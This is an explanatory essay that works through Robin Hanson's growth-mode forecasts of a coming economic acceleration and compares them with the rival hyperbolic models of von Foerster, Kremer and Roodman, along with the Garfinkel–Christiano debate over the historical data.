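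The two-sector picture fits the sum of exponentials well, because the exponential terms add up to world product and each has a definite size. The farming term makes up a little over 1% of output in 10,000 BC and the industry term about 2% in 1800, which are believable sizes for the beginnings of farming and modern industry. Hanson points out that populations living on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before about 5000 BC, as one would expect if the two economies existed side by side. But the sum also includes the 58-year mode, which he cannot match to any sector.

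In the CES model, Hanson interprets the powers as a measure of how the sectors affected each other. Sectors were substitutes if the power is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Hunters and farmers competed for land and labour, which is consistent with a power of 2.4. Industry and farming helped each other, which is consistent with a low power. Better farming freed workers for industry, and farms adopted industrial technology.

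This account of industry is plausible as history, but the low power is weak evidence for it. Like farming, industry reached different places at different times. That alone would make world growth speed up gradually, even if the sectors didn't benefit each other, so the curve is consistent with both explanations. Hanson also recognizes that the date of 2020 means the old mode can't literally be farming, since much of the economy outside farming would then have to belong to the "old" mode.

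He therefore looks for another activity that was already growing at the new rate before the economy was, and proposes science. He takes his figures from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, whose *Little Science, Big Science* appeared in 1963. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product was doubling about once a century. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of engineers in the United States doubled every 10 years.

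Hanson suggests that the old mode may have depended on seeds and artefacts spreading from place to place among people with little specialisation, and the new one on knowledge spreading through networks of specialists who write for each other. If industry's true doubling time is 15 years, as in the sum model, published papers are close to the basic unit of growth. If it is 6.3 years, as in the CES model, the basic unit must be a much broader kind of scientific activity.

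Hanson seems right to say that the coincidence supports this "only weakly". The doubling times of science range from 10 to 20 years depending on what one counts, so some measure was likely to match the sum's doubling time of 15 years. None comes close to the 6.3 years of the model he prefers. The number of journals also doubled only about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750, so science sped up as well, whereas in his account a new sector grows at a constant rate from the start.

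### How closely the curves follow the data

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum of exponentials and 1.7% for the CES model. Since he minimised squared errors in logarithms, these figures may be averages of those squares, in which case 1.8% corresponds to a typical miss of about 13%. They can hardly be percentages of world product, because the curves miss the growth in some periods by 10% to 30%. In De Long's preferred series, world product grew 3.2-fold from the year 1 to 1500, 3.0-fold from 1500 to 1800 and 6.3-fold from 1800 to 1900. With the rounded parameters, the sum of exponentials gives 3.5, 3.8 and 4.6 for these periods, and the CES model gives 3.3, 3.4 and 5.7.

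A miss of that size is still small compared with the uncertainty in the early population figures. Both curves fit the points about as closely as anyone could ask, so the data give little basis for choosing between them. The CES model's total squared error is 8.5% smaller, a difference Hanson calls modest.

Hanson also fitted a hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. Its average error of 10% makes it a much worse fit, but a simple hyperbola has only two or three adjustable parameters, compared with eight. A fair comparison would need a statistical test that accounts for the extra parameters, and he doesn't run one. A comment in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* makes the same criticism of his paper and nearly all the rest of the literature, where systematic discussion of how to measure the quality of a fit is rare.

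Such a test would also have to account for errors that persist for centuries. Hanson notes that most of the remaining error comes from fluctuations that last roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Output that is above the curve in one century is therefore likely to be above it in the next, so the 54 points contain much less information than 54 independent points would.

When Hanson revised his data for prehistory, the fitted hunting modes changed, but the farming and industry modes hardly did. The March draft that Finney quotes covered only the last million years and came before Hanson announced his replacement figures for prehistory in April 2000. In that draft, he needed five exponentials for the sum and four for the CES model, because hunting took up two modes instead of one. In the CES version, the first hunting mode doubled every 1,367,000 years and the second every 130,000. Farming doubled every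 908 years in the March draft and every 909 in the May draft, and industry doubled every 6.3 years in both.

The hunting row of the table depends on what one believes about prehistory, but the two modern rows don't. Replacing two figures merged two hunting modes into one and raised the hunting-to-farming speed-up from 143 to 246.

Hanson tested both models on the twentieth century by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict growth over the next hundred years. World product actually rose by a factor of 37 in that time. The sum of exponentials, which Hanson likes less, predicted a factor of 35. The CES model predicted only 22, mainly because it placed the midpoint of the industrial transition in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's final doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concludes that the fits are better at estimating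 growth rates than dates. But the economy has not yet been observed to double in six years, so the agreement shows that the estimate is stable, not that it is correct.

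## How the next mode's speed, date and onset are calculated

The fitted curves describe only the past, so projecting the next mode requires an assumption about what the next transition will share with earlier ones. Hanson treats each transition as a draw of two numbers, the speed-up factor and the mode length, from distributions that stay the same over time. Under this assumption, each past value is a sample from the same distribution as the next one.

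Hanson then applies the past values one at a time. He calculates how fast the economy would grow if the next speed-up matched the one from hunting to farming, then if it matched the one from farming to industry, and so on. He doesn't average the results or assign them probabilities. He must also assume that a faster mode is possible, though he grants that the economy may instead be approaching fundamental limits.

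The Foresight Institute's *singularity part 2*, a commentary on Hanson's 2008 article, calls the size of the next jump the key issue and describes his answer as a guess that it will be in the range of the previous ones. That seems a fair description. He bases the guess on how regular the past values look, which depends on the formula used to fit them.

### Speed

The next mode's doubling time is the present mode's doubling time divided by a past speed-up factor. The table gives the results for both of Hanson's fits, the CES combination and the sum of four exponentials.

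| Past speed-up that the next one repeats | CES fit: factor | Next doubling time, from 6.3 years | Sum of exponentials: factor | Next doubling time, from 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to hunting | 150 | 2.1 weeks | 150 | 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 250 | 1.3 weeks | 270 | 0.05 years |
| Farming to industry | 140 | 2.3 weeks | – | – |
| Farming to the 58-year mode | – | – | 15 | 1 year |
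| The 58-year mode to industry | – | – | 4 | 4 years |

For example, farming doubled every 909 years, which is 144 times 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by 144 gives 2.3 weeks.

The three CES results differ by less than a factor of two, and Hanson calls them "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The sum of exponentials fits the same data about as well, but Hanson's sample doubling times for it range from about three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, which is below the 30% that counts as explosive and much slower than the growth he is known for forecasting.

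The two mild values both come from the mode that doubles every 58 years, which Hanson regards as a patch for a slow transition. Without it, farming gives way directly to industry with a factor of 57, and the next mode's doubling time comes out at about three months. Keeping the 58-year mode creates a different problem, because the factors in chronological order are then 150, 270, 15 and 4, which looks more like a decline than like draws from a fixed distribution.

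### Six years or fifteen

The forecast depends as much on the current doubling time as on the speed-up factor. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson forecasts a doubling time of a week to a month. That fits his speed-up factors of 60 to 250 only if the current doubling time is about six years, rather than the 15 years he gives there.

Dividing 6.3 years by the two factors gives 5.5 weeks and 1.3 weeks. The article doesn't show the calculation, so it is only an inference that Hanson used the final doubling time from his CES fit. His earlier essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, makes the inference more likely because it also treats six years as industry's true doubling time.

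But the factor of 60 is 900 years divided by 15. If industry doubles every 6.3 years, the speed-up from farming was a factor of 144. The article's range therefore seems to take its smaller factor from a 15-year doubling time and its starting point from a 6.3-year one. Using 15 years throughout gives three weeks to three months, and using 6.3 years throughout gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

When the next speed-up repeats the one from farming to industry, the starting point enters the calculation twice. If industry doubles every *b* years, the factor is 909/*b*, and

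next doubling time = *b* ÷ (909/*b*) = *b*² / 909.

The next mode's doubling time is 2.3 weeks if *b* is 6.3 years, and three months if *b* is 15 years. Official growth figures for 2025 and 2026 imply that the economy doubles every 20 to 28 years, which would make the next mode's doubling time five to ten months. Even ten months would be very fast by any past standard, though it is about 20 times slower than the paper's preferred estimate.

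The CES curve reaches a doubling time of 6.3 years only once the transition to industry is complete, so the fastest projections start from a growth rate that the world economy has never reached.

### Date

To estimate the next mode's date, Hanson assumes that industry will last as many doublings as some earlier mode did. He counts doublings in two ways. The first measures, in doublings, how much a mode has raised world product above what the earlier modes alone would have produced. The second counts how often the mode's own curve doubles while that mode is the largest. He gives ten sample dates in all.

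| If industry lasts as long as | Sum of exponentials, first rule | CES fit, first rule | CES fit, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 58-year mode | 1963 | – | – |
| Farming | 2032 | 1976 | 2067 |
| Hunting | 2066 | 1996 | 2075 |
| The growth of animal brains | 2162 | 2072 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates, 1963, 1976 and 1996, have passed without a transition. All three had already passed when Hanson published them. (His date of 2066 also looks about 15 years too late. Hunting was only 1.2 doublings longer than farming, so at 15 years per doubling it should come about 18 years after 2032.)

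Farming dominates the CES fit from 4856 BC to 2020, which is 6,875 years, or 7.56 doublings of 909 years each. Industry then takes over and doubles every 6.3 years, so under the second rule its 7.56 doublings take 48 years and end in about 2067.

Under the first rule, by contrast, industry had already lasted for more doublings than either earlier human mode by 2000. Its transition was so slow that it added more than nine doublings to world product while farming still counted as the larger mode. Changing the counting rule moves the date based on farming from 1976 to 2067 and the date based on hunting from 1996 to 2075, a delay of 80 to 90 years with the same data and fitted curve. Hanson gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other, but the second has the advantage that its dates haven't already passed without a new mode appearing.

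The dates Hanson published later follow the first rule and the comparison with animal brains, which went through 16 doublings. In the 2004 essay he counts a bit over nine doublings for industry and expects the next mode within about seven more, or 70 years. In IEEE Spectrum he counts ten, which makes the next transition "already overdue" by comparison with hunting and farming, or due by around 2075 by comparison with brains. Six more doublings would have to take 11 years each to finish by 2075. At the article's doubling time of 15 years, they would last until about 2098. Here too, the published figure seems to assume that growth will keep speeding up along the CES curve.

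Growth has so far been slower than the forecast assumes. If a transition comes when the economy reaches a certain size, as Hanson's explanation of the modes suggests, slower growth postpones it. In the CES fit, industry had completed 9.2 doublings by 2000, which leaves 6.8 to reach 16. At the official doubling times of 20 to 28 years, the remaining doublings would take until between about 2136 and 2190, rather than 2072. This overstates the delay somewhat, because official statistics leave out De Long's adjustment for new kinds of goods.

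### Why Hanson trusts the speed more than the date

Hanson tested the method by refitting both formulas to the data up to 1900. World product actually grew by a factor of 37 over the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials predicted a factor of 35, while the CES fit predicted only 22 because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that timing estimates "seem less reliable than growth rate estimates".

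With industry doubling every 6.4 years instead of 6.3, the next mode's doubling time is still between 1.4 and 2.4 weeks. The dates under the second rule all become about 40 years later, moving from 2067, 2075 and 2120 to roughly 2109, 2117 and 2162.

However, this check is easier than the forecast itself. By 1900 the industrial transition was well under way, so the fit only had to project where a visible acceleration was heading, whereas the forecast is of a transition that has not begun.

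A closer parallel would be a forecaster in the farming era who knew the earlier modes and applied Hanson's method. The speed-up factors of 150 and 250 would have given a next doubling time of 6.0 or 3.7 years. That is very close to the 6.3 years of the CES fit, but two and a half to four times too fast if industry's true doubling time is 15 years. If the forecaster had assumed that farming would last as many doublings as hunting, 8.9 at 909 years each, the predicted end would have been about the year 3240, some 1,200 years too late. Assuming as many doublings as in the brain era would have moved it to almost 9700.

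This exercise isn't independent evidence, since it largely restates the similarity between Hanson's speed-up factors. But it shows how large the errors in dates are relative to the economy's doubling time. An error of 1,200 years is 1.3 doublings of the farming economy. In the industrial era, an error of 1.3 doublings would be eight years if industry doubles every 6.3 years, and about 20 if it doubles every 15.

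### Onset

The onset is the part of the transition in which people could first notice faster growth. Hanson describes it with a third number from past growth, the CES power, which sets how abruptly a new mode takes over. In his paper's scenario, the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks and has the same low power as industry, 0.094. The 2041 start date is only an illustration, and he says a transition beginning at any other time would look very similar.

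In that scenario, the growth rate in 2040 is less than 0.4% above its previous level, so a rate of 6% a year would rise to at most 6.02%. In 2041 it is 6% above the previous level, or about 6.4% a year. By 2047, if nothing slows growth, the economy has grown by a larger factor after 2040 than it did from two million BC until 2040. In the CES fit, the economy doubles about 26 times up to the year 2000 and about three more times by 2040. At one doubling every 2.3 weeks, 29 doublings take 15 months.

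The 2004 essay gives yearly growth rates for a similar scenario. It doesn't explain where they come from, but the formula for the CES combination reproduces them closely. The calculation in the table starts from 6% annual growth, adds half a percentage point in 2041, and uses the same doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same power.

| Year | Growth rate in the essay | Continuous growth rate from the formula | Doubling time from the formula |
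|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 6% | 6% | 11 years |
| 2041 | about 6.5% | 6.5% | 11 years |
| 2042 | 8% | 8% | 8 years |
| 2043 | 14% | 15% | 4.5 years |
| 2044 | 50% | 46% | 18 months |
| 2045 | 150% | 168% | 5 months |
| 2046 | 500% | 530% | 7 weeks |
| 2047 | – | 1,080% | 3.3 weeks |
| 2048 | – | 1,420% | 2.5 weeks |

The match suggests that the essay's percentages are continuous rates. A continuous rate of 500% multiplies output by e^5, or about 148, in a year, while an ordinary yearly increase of 500% multiplies it by six. This difference puzzled an early reader of the paper. The growth rate on a graph in the March 2000 draft seemed to reach about 8, and he asked Hanson whether this was a logarithm, since doubling every two weeks should give something like sixty million.

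Under the formula, the warning is short because the extra growth from the new mode multiplies by about 4.4 every year while the mode is still small. Hanson takes half a percentage point as a typical yearly fluctuation, so the increase in 2041 would pass unnoticed. By 2042 the increase is about two points, and by 2044 the economy is on the way to doubling annually. Hanson writes that the change goes "from barely noticeable to overwhelming" within five years.

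The 2008 article describes the same scenario in words. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Hanson writes that within three years of a noticeable departure from typical fluctuations, the economy would begin to double every year, and within two more years it might grow a million-fold. He adds that a transition as abrupt as the one to farming would be even more sudden. With farming's power of 2.4 and a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the new mode's weight in growth would rise from 10% to 90% in about six weeks, compared with three years with industry's power.

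These lengths scale with the final doubling time. At industry's power, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 68 of the new mode's doubling times. That rise would take nearly six years for a mode that doubled monthly and 17 years for one that doubled every three months. Governments and investors would have far more time to react to a growth rate that climbed for 17 years than to one that climbed for three. A short onset therefore depends on the same six-year starting point as the fastest speeds.

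The scenario's starting growth rate of 6% also comes from the CES curve, which gives 6.1% for 2040. That is twice the growth that the International Monetary Fund forecasts for 2026. If growth stays near 3%, the same half-point increase would be somewhat easier to notice, but the extra growth would multiply just as fast.

Hanson himself had argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Journal of Transhumanism, June 1998) that new technology spreads too slowly for a quick change of mode. According to the abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, the article explains growth by the supply of and demand for investment capital. In the familiar slow mode, the amount people demand for postponing consumption limits returns on investment, whereas in a fast mode only the world's wealth limits investment. Hanson estimated from historical trends that the switch was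 about a century and a half away.

When Finney reposted the 2004 essay, he quoted this article's conclusion that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very broadly applicable technologies, such as the computer. A single new technology therefore seemed unlikely to push the economy quickly into very fast growth. Finney asked how Hanson would reconcile that with an onset of five years. The article's argument is based on how investment works, while the later forecast is based on the shape of a past transition and doesn't model investment. An outside view can't settle which is right, because it doesn't identify causes.

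### How the forecast changed

On 5 June 1998, Hanson announced the growth-mode forecast on a mailing list, predicting the switch in about 50 years. The article from the same month used his other method and put the switch a century and a half away.

The sum of exponentials gives the doubling time in that first announcement, between one month and four years. In the Hanson draft of March 2000, the speed-up factors for that formula run from 3.7 to about 160. Dividing 15 years by these factors gives doubling times from about four years down to about five weeks. The same draft contains the CES fit, and its abstract already gives a doubling time in weeks. The forecast doubling time seems to have become much shorter mainly because Hanson came to prefer another formula for the same history.

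His confidence also varied within that year. In March, he wrote in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000) that "we should expect a dramatic transition" within the next century if the modes are comparable. In April, he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, which gave him a third large speed-up, and called the result "a fantastic and radical prediction". By December, he wrote only that a new mode "might appear".

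Hanson's book about a society of emulated human brains, *The Age of Em* (2016), and its website give several estimates of the economy's doubling time. The website gives "every few weeks" in one place and less than a month in another. The book's summary gives "roughly every month or so, or even faster", and the chapter on past eras gives every few weeks or months.

| Source | Next doubling time | Arrival | Onset |
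|---|---|---|---|
| Mailing-list message, June 1998 | One month to four years | Within 50 years or so | – |
| Paper, May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the CES fit | Within the next century | More growth within six years than in all earlier history |
| Paper, December 2000 | Days | Within the next century | – |
| Essay, 2004 | 7 to 16 days | Within about 70 years | Barely noticeable to overwhelming within five years |
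| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | A week to a month | Overdue, or by around 2075 | Doubling yearly within three years |
| Overcoming Bias, about 2010 | A month or less | Within a century or so | Within five years |
| The Age of Em, 2016 | A few weeks or months | Within a century or so | Within roughly five years |

The 2004 range is the fastest because it includes one more speed-up, from the expansion of the universe to the growth of animal brains. Hanson puts that speed-up at a factor of about 300, and six years divided by 300 is about seven days. The version in the book's chapter on past eras is the slowest since 1998. It puts past speed-ups at six to eight doublings of the growth rate, or factors of 64 to 256. Dividing the observed doubling time of 15 years by these factors gives three weeks to three months, hence "a few weeks or months".

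The stated speed-ups have also become smaller over the years. Each mode grew more than 100 times as fast as the last in the papers of 2000, at least 150 times in the 2004 essay, and at least 60 times in 2008. In a September 2016 interview, published by Fox Business as *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next One*, Hanson put it at "50 or more times faster". He has also allowed more time for the onset, at least sometimes. In a talk about the book, he gives the transition "ten years or less", and a post on Overcoming Bias has the same figure.

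The predicted arrival date has moved later, from "within 50 years" in 1998 (by about 2048) to "within a century or so" in 2016 (by about 2116). A reader of the post on Overcoming Bias complained that this is not much of a prediction, because most people who heard it will be dead before anyone can check it. The complaint is fair about the date, but the prediction about the onset is easier to test once growth begins to rise, since on Hanson's account an increase too small to notice in one year should be unmistakable two or three years later. In the chapter on past eras, Hanson describes the basis of all these figures as "poorly understood empirical regularities taken from only a few data points".

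## The rival view that growth accelerated continuously

Hanson's speed-up factors are meaningful only if growth jumped from one steady rate to another. Other researchers think growth has accelerated continuously because the world has grown larger, and that the arrival of farming and of industry were small deviations from one rising curve. If they are right, there are no past jumps from which to estimate the next one. Extending their curve gives a more extreme forecast than Hanson's, because it reaches infinity on a date in this century.

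### Why the curve reaches infinity

Roodman writes the idea as an equation for the growth rate:

growth rate of *Y* = *s* × *Y*^*B*.

Here *Y* is world product or world population, the growth rate is continuous, and *s* is a constant that sets the scale. The power *B* determines how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is 0, the growth rate is always *s*, and growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If *B* is 0.5, an economy has to be four times as large to grow twice as fast.

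The growth rate is the yearly increase, d*Y*/d*t*, divided by *Y*, so the equation also says that

d*Y*/d*t* = *s* × *Y*^(1 + *B*).

The easiest way to solve it for positive *B* is to follow the quantity *Y*^(−*B*), which shrinks as *Y* grows and would be zero if *Y* were infinite. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate −*B* × *Y*^(−*B* − 1) × d*Y*/d*t*. Substituting the equation for d*Y*/d*t* cancels all the powers of *Y* and leaves −*B* × *s*, which is constant. So *Y*^(−*B*) falls in a straight line from its starting value, *Y*₀^(−*B*), and reaches zero after

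time left = *Y*₀^(−*B*) / (*B* × *s*) = 1 / (*B* × current growth rate).

The last step works because the current growth rate is *s* × *Y*₀^*B*. For the curve 200 / (200 − *t*), *B* is 1 and growth starts at 0.5% a year, so the time left is 1/0.005, or 200 years. With the same starting growth and a *B* of 0.5, it would be 400 years. There is a finite date for any *B* above zero, but not for a *B* of zero.

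### Doomsday in November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, published the best-known forecast of this kind in *Doomsday*. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up, because they compete for food. But people can communicate and work together against nature, so the engineers supposed that a larger human population might grow faster.

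To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit was

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99,

with infinity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. That is Friday, 13 November 2026. The typical miss was about 7%. The power of 0.99 corresponds to a *B* of 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population.

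Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. The formula did fit the data, though later authors take the prophecy as a joke.

The table compares the formula with the population figures that Kremer compiled up to 1990 and with rounded figures since then.

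| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | nearly 8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | a little over 8 |

For three decades after the paper appeared, the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1990 the actual population was still 6% higher. For 2000 the formula gave 6.9 billion, well above the figure of about 6 billion that De Long reports for the late 1990s. The gap then widened, and for early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people.

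The formula's failure showed in the growth rate before it showed in the total population. In the 1980s, population grew by 1.8% a year, while the formula required an average of 2.4%. The total was still above the curve only because it had grown rapidly in earlier decades. A forecaster who checks such a curve only against population levels can therefore miss for years that it has stopped working.

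### More people, more ideas

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave the curve an economic explanation. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and more output supports more people, who then have more ideas. The loop depends on any number of people being able to use the same idea at once. A plough design takes the same effort to invent whether one village uses it or a thousand do.

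In the simplest version of the model, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however large the population is. Doubling the population therefore doubles the number of improvements, so technology grows at the rate *q* × population, where *q* measures how inventive each person is.

The rest of the loop is Malthus's argument that people multiply until any gain in income is gone. Land is fixed, and if it accounts for a third of output, income per person is proportional to technology divided by the cube root of population. For income to stay the same, population must therefore grow three times as fast as technology. Putting the two halves together gives

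growth rate of population = 3 × *q* × population,

which is Roodman's equation with *B* equal to 1.

Kremer tested this by comparing the growth rate of population with its size in 37 periods between 1,000,000 BC and 1990. If ideas didn't depend on the number of people, there should be no relationship. Each extra billion people went with growth 0.52 percentage points a year faster (standard error 0.03). The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as it should if the model is right, and accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Leaving out everything before 200 BC hardly changes the slope. But when he used 11 evenly spaced periods instead, the slope roughly doubled, to 1.11, so the strength of the relationship is less certain than its existence.

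The first slope implies nearly the same doomsday date as the 1960 paper. At the 1990 population of 5.33 billion, it gives growth of 2.8% a year. With *B* equal to 1, the time left is 1/0.028, or about 36 years, which puts doomsday around 2026. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because both fits rest on the same kind of population estimates.

A line through world totals also can't show that having more people leads to more ideas, since both might have risen for some other reason. Kremer compared societies that had no technological contact. Those with more land, and so more people to begin with, had faster technological change, as the model predicts. Modern countries wouldn't have worked for this comparison because technology spreads between them. Kremer notes that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but the technologies it could use were invented by at least as many people as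 those Zaire could use.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The simple model assumes that any gain in income immediately increases the population. In a fuller version, Kremer limits how fast population can respond. Technology accelerates until population can no longer keep up, and income per person begins to rise. At low incomes, this makes population grow even faster, but beyond a certain income, people have fewer children.

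He lists several reasons other economists had given for this change. When wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, and the effect is larger when women's wages rise relative to men's. Parents also spend more on educating each child, and the flow of support between generations changes. In this account, human population growth slows because people have become richer, whereas the fruit fly population grows more slowly because the flies have run out of food.

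World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman. Population has more than doubled since the peak, so a *B* of 1 would have required the growth rate to more than double too. The population formula stopped holding because it depended on greater output producing more people, which no longer happened.

Total output could still accelerate if it produced ideas in some other way. Kremer discusses a variant of his model by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology becomes harder to improve as it advances. In the long run, technology then grows at a rate proportional to population's growth rate rather than its size, so if population stayed constant, progress would gradually slow toward zero. This variant fits the distant past almost as well as the simple model does. Under one set of plausible assumptions, it makes population growth proportional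 to population to the power 0.9 instead of 1, a difference that is hard to detect in the historical data. The data are therefore also compatible with a future in which growth fades away.

Roodman is more optimistic about the link from output to ideas, because richer societies spend more on research. He illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose that investment doubles all four in a generation. The economy then has twice as many inputs and uses each twice as productively, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each stock grows by four units, from 2 to 6. Inputs and productivity both triple, and output rises ninefold to 36.

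But labour is one of the inputs that grow through investment in this example, and low birth rates stop it from growing that way. Roodman acknowledges that an important input growing at its own fixed rate can keep the whole system from exploding. Whether the loop still works for output therefore depends on how much production and research need people, and on whether anything can replace them.

### Roodman's random growth

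Roodman fits his equation to world product since 10,000 BC and adds random shocks, whose effects carry forward. If a plague reduces output, the smaller economy also grows more slowly, which delays later growth. He estimates *B* at about 0.55, which means the growth rate doubles when world product becomes about 3.5 times as large.

Roodman used the fitted model to simulate thousands of alternative histories starting in 10,000 BC. In a sample of 20, one economy explodes by 3000 BC, while some have still not exploded by AD 5000. The median explosion comes in 1527. Actual world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit for a model with so few parameters.

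When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Within the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69, but Roodman notes that his simulations don't allow for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and finding where the next figure fell in the range of its predictions. If the model were right, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, with no runs of high or low values. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and 1870 and 1913 were both above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. All four results since 1990 were low. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent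 growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

Recent growth has been well below the rate implied by the formula for the time left. If infinite output was 28 years away in 2019 and *B* is 0.55, the economy should have been growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. It had doubled since 2000, a continuous rate of only 3.6%. Using the International Monetary Fund's growth forecast of 3.1% for 2026, the formula gives 60 years, which moves the date of infinite output to about 2086.

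This calculation ignores the random shocks, but it makes 2047 look early even if one accepts the equation. The size of the economy in 2019 fits a curve that ends in 2047, while its growth rate fits one that ends about 40 years later. Population was in a similar position in the 1980s, when its level was still on the doomsday curve but its growth rate no longer was. Output may not follow population away from the curve, since growth has slowed before and recovered.

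### A month as a moment or as a mode

On a hyperbolic curve, an economy that doubles every month is something that the world passes through very briefly. With *B* at 0.55, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55 each time output doubles, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.55), or about 68%, as long as the last. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years. The whole endless series adds up to

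20 / (1 − 0.683) = 63 years.

At any point on the curve, the time left is about 3.2 times the length of the next doubling.

| Length of the next doubling | Time left until infinity |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 63 years |
| 5 years | 16 years |
| 1 year | 3.2 years |
| 1 month | 3.2 months |
| 2 weeks | 6.3 weeks |

If growth accelerates continuously, output doubles in a month only about three months before it would become infinite. The next doubling takes three weeks, the one after that takes two, and output grows without limit in the time that remains. In Hanson's account, the economy instead settles at its new growth rate. If it doubles every month, output grows eightfold every three months for as long as the mode lasts.

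The curve also gives far more warning. Growth rises all the way from a 20-year doubling to a one-year doubling, which takes about 60 years, compared with about three years from the first signs in Hanson's scenario. A forecaster who believes in the curve should therefore be worried by decades of flat growth. One who believes in modes has less reason to be, because steady growth is what a mode looks like from inside. (Hanson's preferred CES fit is an exception, since it also has growth still rising today.)

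### The dispute over the evidence

Hanson found that a hyperbola fits much worse than his growth modes, with an average error of 10% compared with less than 2%. This is evidence against a smooth curve, but weaker evidence against Roodman's model, which allows for shocks that can push output off its path for centuries.

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* focuses on the period between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. On both views, growth was slow in 10,000 BC and fast in 1900, so they differ mainly on what happened in between. If growth accelerated continuously, it should have risen throughout the farming era.

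Garfinkel argues that Kremer's fit to the whole record confirms that growth increased but can't show whether it did so gradually. If there had been no growth at all before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards, a regression would still give a *B* well above zero, though the growth rate changed only once. Roodman thinks this criticism goes too far. A wrong curve should leave errors that are all high in one period and all low in another, and Kremer did check how his errors behaved.

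Garfinkel instead fitted the equation to population figures that start in 10,000 BC and stop before industrialization. With data up to 1700, the plausible range for *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the figures were compatible with constant growth (*B* = 0). *B* became clearly positive only when he included data up to about 1750. Giving more weight to longer intervals made *B* positive for most end dates, but mainly because of a single interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC. That interval covers the first transition to farming, when the mode view also predicts a change. Without it, the figures again gave no clear evidence that growth accelerated before industrialization.

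He puts little weight on these results either way, because he regards many of the population figures as close to armchair guesses. The researcher Paul Christiano, who defends continuous acceleration in the discussion below Garfinkel's post, agrees about the figures for the first 1,500 years AD. A higher estimate for the year 1 implies faster growth before that year and slower growth after it. The comparison below multiplies Kremer's estimate for the year 1 by 1.5, the factor Christiano mentions, and leaves the figures for 10,000 BC and 1500 unchanged.

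| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time from 10,000 BC to the year 1 | Doubling time from the year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,800 years | 1,100 years |
| 255 million | 1,700 years | 2,000 years |

On the first line growth speeds up, and on the second it slows down, and the estimates are too uncertain to choose between them.

Christiano and Garfinkel draw different conclusions from this uncertainty. Christiano thinks it removes one piece of evidence for acceleration, but that the rest still shows acceleration over longer periods and since 1500. He considers a single rule in which growth rises with the size of the economy, plus noise, a simpler starting point than three unrelated growth rates. A model with more parameters should fit better even when it is wrong. The best data are also the most recent, and they show growth rising for centuries after 1500, which three exponentials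 in sequence describe badly. He suspects people take the three-mode model seriously mainly because of a popular sense that there were two great revolutions.

Garfinkel answers that a change of regime could easily take a few hundred years and needn't follow a neat formula, since new methods spread unevenly around the world. The rise after 1500 also had an unusual cause, the arrival from the Americas of maize and potatoes, which grew on land too poor for wheat or rice and allowed population to surge in both Europe and China. If their arrival was a lucky accident, the rise is weak evidence for a general law of growth.

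He sympathizes with the economic historians, most of whom, as far as he can tell, treat the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth worked. It began in Britain, which had about a thirtieth of China's population, and most historians see no sign that China was close to a similar breakthrough. Countries of similar size have also grown at very different rates in modern times, as North and South Korea have, so barriers other than a small population can hold growth back for decades. Before industry, nearly all economies also depended on plants for energy, as food, fodder or firewood, and fossil fuels removed that limit.

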